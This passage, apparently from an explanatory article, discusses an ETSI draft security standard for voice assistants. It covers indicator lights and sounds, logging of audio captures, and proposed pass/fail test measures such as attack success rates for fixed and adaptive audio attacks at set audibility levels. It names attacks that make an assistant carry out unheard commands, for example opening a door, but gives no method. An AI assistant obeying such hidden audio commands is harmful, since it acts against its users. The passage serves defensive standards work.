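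Other parts of the draft could limit the harm from an attack that gets through. An assistant that listens for a wake-up word must show a light or make a sound when it processes audio beyond that first step, so someone who hears no command might still notice the device responding. Listening tests that use only the audio clip miss this, so a test of a complete product should include its lights and sounds.

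Assistants with medium- or high-impact functions must also log when they capture audio, and users must have access to the entries that affect their privacy. ETSI's example is a list of every time the assistant processed a voice command. Such a list could reveal an attack, but only after the assistant had carried out the command, such as opening a door. Users can turn logging off, and few are likely to check the log regularly.

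#### What a testable requirement could look like

The draft already uses pass or fail verdicts, so it could include separate minimum results. For example, it could require a manufacturer to state the highest attack success rate at a given level of audibility, for both fixed and adaptive attacks, and the share of ordinary commands that still work. An assessor could check these figures using ETSI's rooms and sound levels. ETSI has not set pass marks for its own performance measures, so choosing the limits would take new work.

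Industry certification may offer another route. PSA Certified (2025), a security certification scheme, has invited comments on a profile for smart speakers and voice assistants.

In either case, the standard should fix the procedure but let laboratories update the list of attacks. Attack methods change faster than European standards, so a fixed list would eventually reward products for stopping attacks that nobody uses any more.
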